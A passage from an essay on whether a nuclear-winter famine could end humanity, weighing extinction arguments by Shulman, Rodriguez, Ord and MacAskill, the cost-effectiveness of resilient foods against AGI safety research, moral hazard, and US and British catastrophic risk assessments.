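Besides counting deaths, longtermists give great weight to a catastrophe's effects on people in the distant future, and many are especially concerned with human extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On this view, the priority of food preparation depends on whether a famine that killed billions would also end humanity or permanently damage its prospects.

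In *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012), Carl Shulman considered a year with almost no sunlight. He argued that grain stocks would last close to half a year if people stopped feeding them to animals, and that slaughtered livestock would provide about as much food as the grain. Reducing waste would make both last longer. He concluded that these supplies could plausibly keep most people alive for a year without agriculture, and smaller populations for much longer, if people shared the food well.

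Shulman's livestock estimate is too high. He thought the slaughter might yield a year's meat production, which was about 300 million tonnes. That much meat contains roughly 600 trillion kcal, enough to feed today's population for five weeks, or about a third as long as the grain stocks he described would. His conclusion about extinction still holds, because feeding ten million people for ten years would take about 22 million tonnes of grain, less than 3 per cent of the stocks that USDA expects at the end of the 2026/27 season.

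Shulman named social collapse and fighting as the main obstacles to using the food. Luisa Rodriguez took up that problem in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), which examined catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. Leftover food and goods would give the survivors a "grace period" of a year to a decade in which to learn to farm and fish, and it would last longer if there were fewer survivors. She expected violent competition for supplies at first, but thought it would mostly stop once there was enough for those still alive.

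Rodriguez then asked how badly survivors would have to do for everyone to die. If they live in $n$ separate groups, and each group has a probability $q$ of dying out, the chance of extinction is

$$P = q^{\,n}.$$

If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the chance is 45 per cent, but this assumes that groups the size of a city would nearly always die out completely. She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

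The formula assumes that the groups fail independently. Rodriguez acknowledged that shared causes of failure would make extinction more likely. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a disease or cold spell that killed every group, the risk would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. She also spent only two to three hours studying farming after a nuclear winter, and called her calculation of leftover supplies very rough. She considered only extinction within about a generation, leaving aside a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

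In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord relied less on food stores than on places that could still grow food. He thought New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape attack and the worst of the cold, and found it hard to see why they would not keep most of their technology and institutions. New Zealand's farm surplus supports the food part of this argument. Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

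*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* accepts that the country would probably keep its farms and technology, but disputes that its institutions would survive. More than a billion people might try to get in, desperate governments might attack, trade would stop, and nobody can predict how New Zealanders would react to the deaths of billions elsewhere. Distance and lack of fuel would keep most migrants away. The broader objection, that a society could recover its machines without recovering democracy or personal freedom, is stronger. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who in 2015 thought full recovery significantly more likely than not. He compared humanity to a sapling whose caretaker doesn't understand how trees grow and so can't be sure it would recover from losing 40 per cent of its branches.

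The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even from enormous losses of life. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without stopping technological progress for long. Survivors of a catastrophe today would also inherit books, tools and crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. MacAskill worried more about fuel for rebuilding, because people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach. His argument is not independent of Rodriguez's, since his Forethought Foundation paid for her research and he advised on it.

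In MacAskill's argument, food stores matter mainly as a source of seed. Improved crops survive a dark decade only if people save viable grain and tubers throughout it instead of eating them. A fairly small protected seed reserve could therefore greatly help recovery, even if it could feed very few people.

All four writers think that some people would probably survive, and Willis and colleagues also consider extinction unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals. The larger disagreement is about lasting damage. Denkenberger and colleagues asked researchers how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, and the average answer was 42 per cent. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, estimated 7 per cent. If the chance of a full-scale war over the century is 10 per cent, Ord's figure implies that about 1 such war in 100 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

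Historical evidence is not enough to settle the question, because no recorded catastrophe has killed most of humanity. People who care mainly about those alive now do not need an answer, because several billion deaths are reason enough for them to prepare. The calculation in the table above applies unchanged for them.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing resilient foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every task at least as well as people. They chose AGI safety because many longtermists consider AGI the greatest risk. They reasoned that if preparing resilient foods did better than the field's top priority, it might deserve to be a top priority too.

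The paper runs two versions of the same model. One takes the size of the damage and the effect of preparation from the paper's own survey of researchers, and the other takes them from Sandberg's estimates.

| | Survey version | Sandberg version |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Long-term potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost after a 10% crop loss | 13% | 0.03% |
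| Share of the war's lasting damage that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that the next dollar does more for foods than for AGI safety | 98% | 99% |
| The same for the 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The costs cover planning, research and pilot plants before a disaster. Their full ranges are $26 million to $190 million and $10 million to $100 million. Rivers and colleagues assumed a similar budget of $30 million to $300 million. CGIAR, the network of research centres behind much of the Green Revolution, received $7.1 billion over thirty years. Denkenberger and colleagues thought resilient foods would need much less than CGIAR did, since companies are already developing several of them and a pilot plant typically costs about $10 million.

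With the survey's averages of a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of war, a 42 per cent loss if war occurs and preparations that last 20 years, the expected damage is about 5 per cent of humanity's potential, roughly the same as the model's figure for AGI. Spending on foods ranks higher because the model assumes that around $100 million would prevent 30 per cent of the damage from war, whereas doubling all the work on AGI safety, at a cost of about $3 billion, would prevent about 3 per cent of the damage from AGI.

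The comparison between resilient foods and AGI safety depends mostly on a guess about how well an untested programme would work. Denkenberger and colleagues sent their survey to 32 researchers and received 8 replies, of which 2 came from the paper's authors and 4 from people affiliated with ALLFED. They acknowledged that this probably tilted the answers towards resilient foods. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which would receive much of any new money for this work. Two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety.

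The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, with overall scores of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The harshest evaluator called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40 per cent of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. This evaluator noted that the model seemed to assume food distribution would survive the war. The authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and they had since raised it.

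The same evaluator pointed out that a mediocre case for resilient foods would look good beside a very poor case for AI, and wanted a comparison with doing nothing. The authors responded by comparing their result with the value that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, placed on its last dollar of spending, and found resilient foods about 10,000 times as cost-effective. An advantage that large in a field with professional grant-makers suggests that some inputs are wrong, though the field had also given resilient foods very little attention.

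Another criticism was that the model does not discount future benefits, though economists normally do. Discounting at 3 per cent a year would lower an estimate of lives saved in the next 20 years by only about a quarter, but it would remove nearly all the value of the distant future, on which the comparison with AGI is based.

The authors tested their result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety became more cost-effective for the next dollar. The survey version needed three such changes and Sandberg's needed five. The result is less robust than this implies because the inputs came from a small group of people who know one another's work, so several could easily be too optimistic at once. The margin is also much smaller for the 100-millionth dollar, where foods are about six times as cost-effective as AGI safety in the survey version and three or four times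 in Sandberg's. AGI safety would be more cost-effective there if preparation prevented only 4 per cent of the lasting damage from both war and smaller crop losses, instead of 20 to 30 per cent.

The AGI safety estimate is also out of date. Its inputs predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone who now thinks dangerous AGI is more likely, or closer, would raise the estimate. Earlier AGI would also shorten the time in which food preparations were useful, because it would either destroy humanity or bring much better technology for feeding people. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison for infrastructure loss and has the same problems.

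### Prevention, response and resilience

Denkenberger and colleagues also use a framework called defence in depth, which divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading, and resilience keeps people alive if it does spread. For nuclear famine, arms control is prevention, a ceasefire before more cities burn is response, and resilient foods are resilience. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails, so halving any one of them halves the total risk. Money should then go to whichever layer is cheapest to improve.

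Deaths can be compared in the same way. If a war would kill 360 million people directly and 5 billion by famine, making it 1 per cent less likely prevents about 54 million deaths for each such war expected, while preventing 1 per cent of the famine deaths saves 50 million people. Preventing war therefore saves slightly more lives per percentage point, and it also avoids the destruction of cities. The choice between them also depends on what each percentage point costs. The US government budgeted about $2 billion for nuclear non-proliferation in 2021, while total spending aimed directly at resilient foods for catastrophes had not reached $1 million when the paper appeared. Small sums usually achieve more in a neglected field, but the first few million dollars would achieve little if no resilient food worked until engineers had completed a full-scale pilot.

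Preparation could also make war more likely or more destructive, a problem economists call moral hazard. Fear of nuclear winter may have restrained governments, and Mikhail Gorbachev cited studies of it as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Willis and colleagues describe a long dispute among strategists, some of whom think deterrence works best when countries reject civil defence and stay vulnerable.

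Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure how much moral hazard would reduce the benefit of preparing. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war about tenfold, and arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent while the Cold War lasted. The weapons that governments gave up would have hit less important targets, so the damage from a war fell by perhaps 10 per cent. From this they inferred that moral hazard would cancel about 1 per cent of the benefit, and the two versions of their model use averages of 4 and 0.4 per cent.

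That calculation covers the size of arsenals, not the chance that somebody uses them. In the war just described, a food programme that prevented 30 per cent of famine deaths would still save lives unless it made war 39 per cent more likely. If it prevented only 3 per cent, a 3 per cent increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. The worry that a food programme could make war more likely is therefore most serious when the programme reassures people but cannot feed many of them. A large increase in the chance of war seems unlikely, because leaders would still face the destruction of their own cities.

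### Official risk assessments

The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, set out in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report on catastrophic risks within a year and every ten years after that. They must also supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, including when several kinds of critical infrastructure fail for a long time.

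RAND published the first assessment in 2024, after the deadline. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues accept that a nuclear war could kill billions of people indirectly, but consider these indirect effects harder to predict than those of the explosions. The law calls for estimates of likelihood where feasible, but the assessment deliberately does not focus on probabilities.

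The assessment by Willis and colleagues sorts risks by cause, so it does not treat the loss of agriculture as a separate risk. Its remedies include stockpiling food for nuclear war and developing "replacement resources to sustain populations" for a supereruption. This division makes food preparation look less valuable than it is, because a single programme could help after a war, an eruption or an impact, but only part of its benefit is counted under each hazard. Willis and colleagues recommend more research first, and detailed plans where the evidence is good enough, which could delay plans for nuclear winter by years.

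The law next called for a strategy for meeting basic needs, then a national exercise to test it. Neither the department nor FEMA appears to have published such a strategy for a long loss of food production. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to draw up a national register of risks to infrastructure and to give states, local governments and households a larger role in preparedness. States can store food and organise rationing, but they cannot replace a national harvest or negotiate with foreign exporters.

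National risk registers elsewhere use scales that do not separate the worst catastrophes from much smaller disasters. Britain's 2023 register puts every event with less than a 0.2 per cent chance in its lowest likelihood band and every event with more than 1,000 deaths in its highest fatality band. A supereruption that starved a billion people could therefore share a square on the chart with a rare industrial accident. Officials who rank risks by their position on such a chart cannot see that the eruption would be a million times worse.

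In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, an opinion article from September 2026, Jehn urges governments to include nuclear war, huge eruptions and continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments. He also wants them to agree on trade rules before an emergency and to fund pilot projects in foods that need little sunlight or fertiliser. Adding the hazards to the assessments would cost almost nothing and would give a ministry the job of working out how long the country's food would last.
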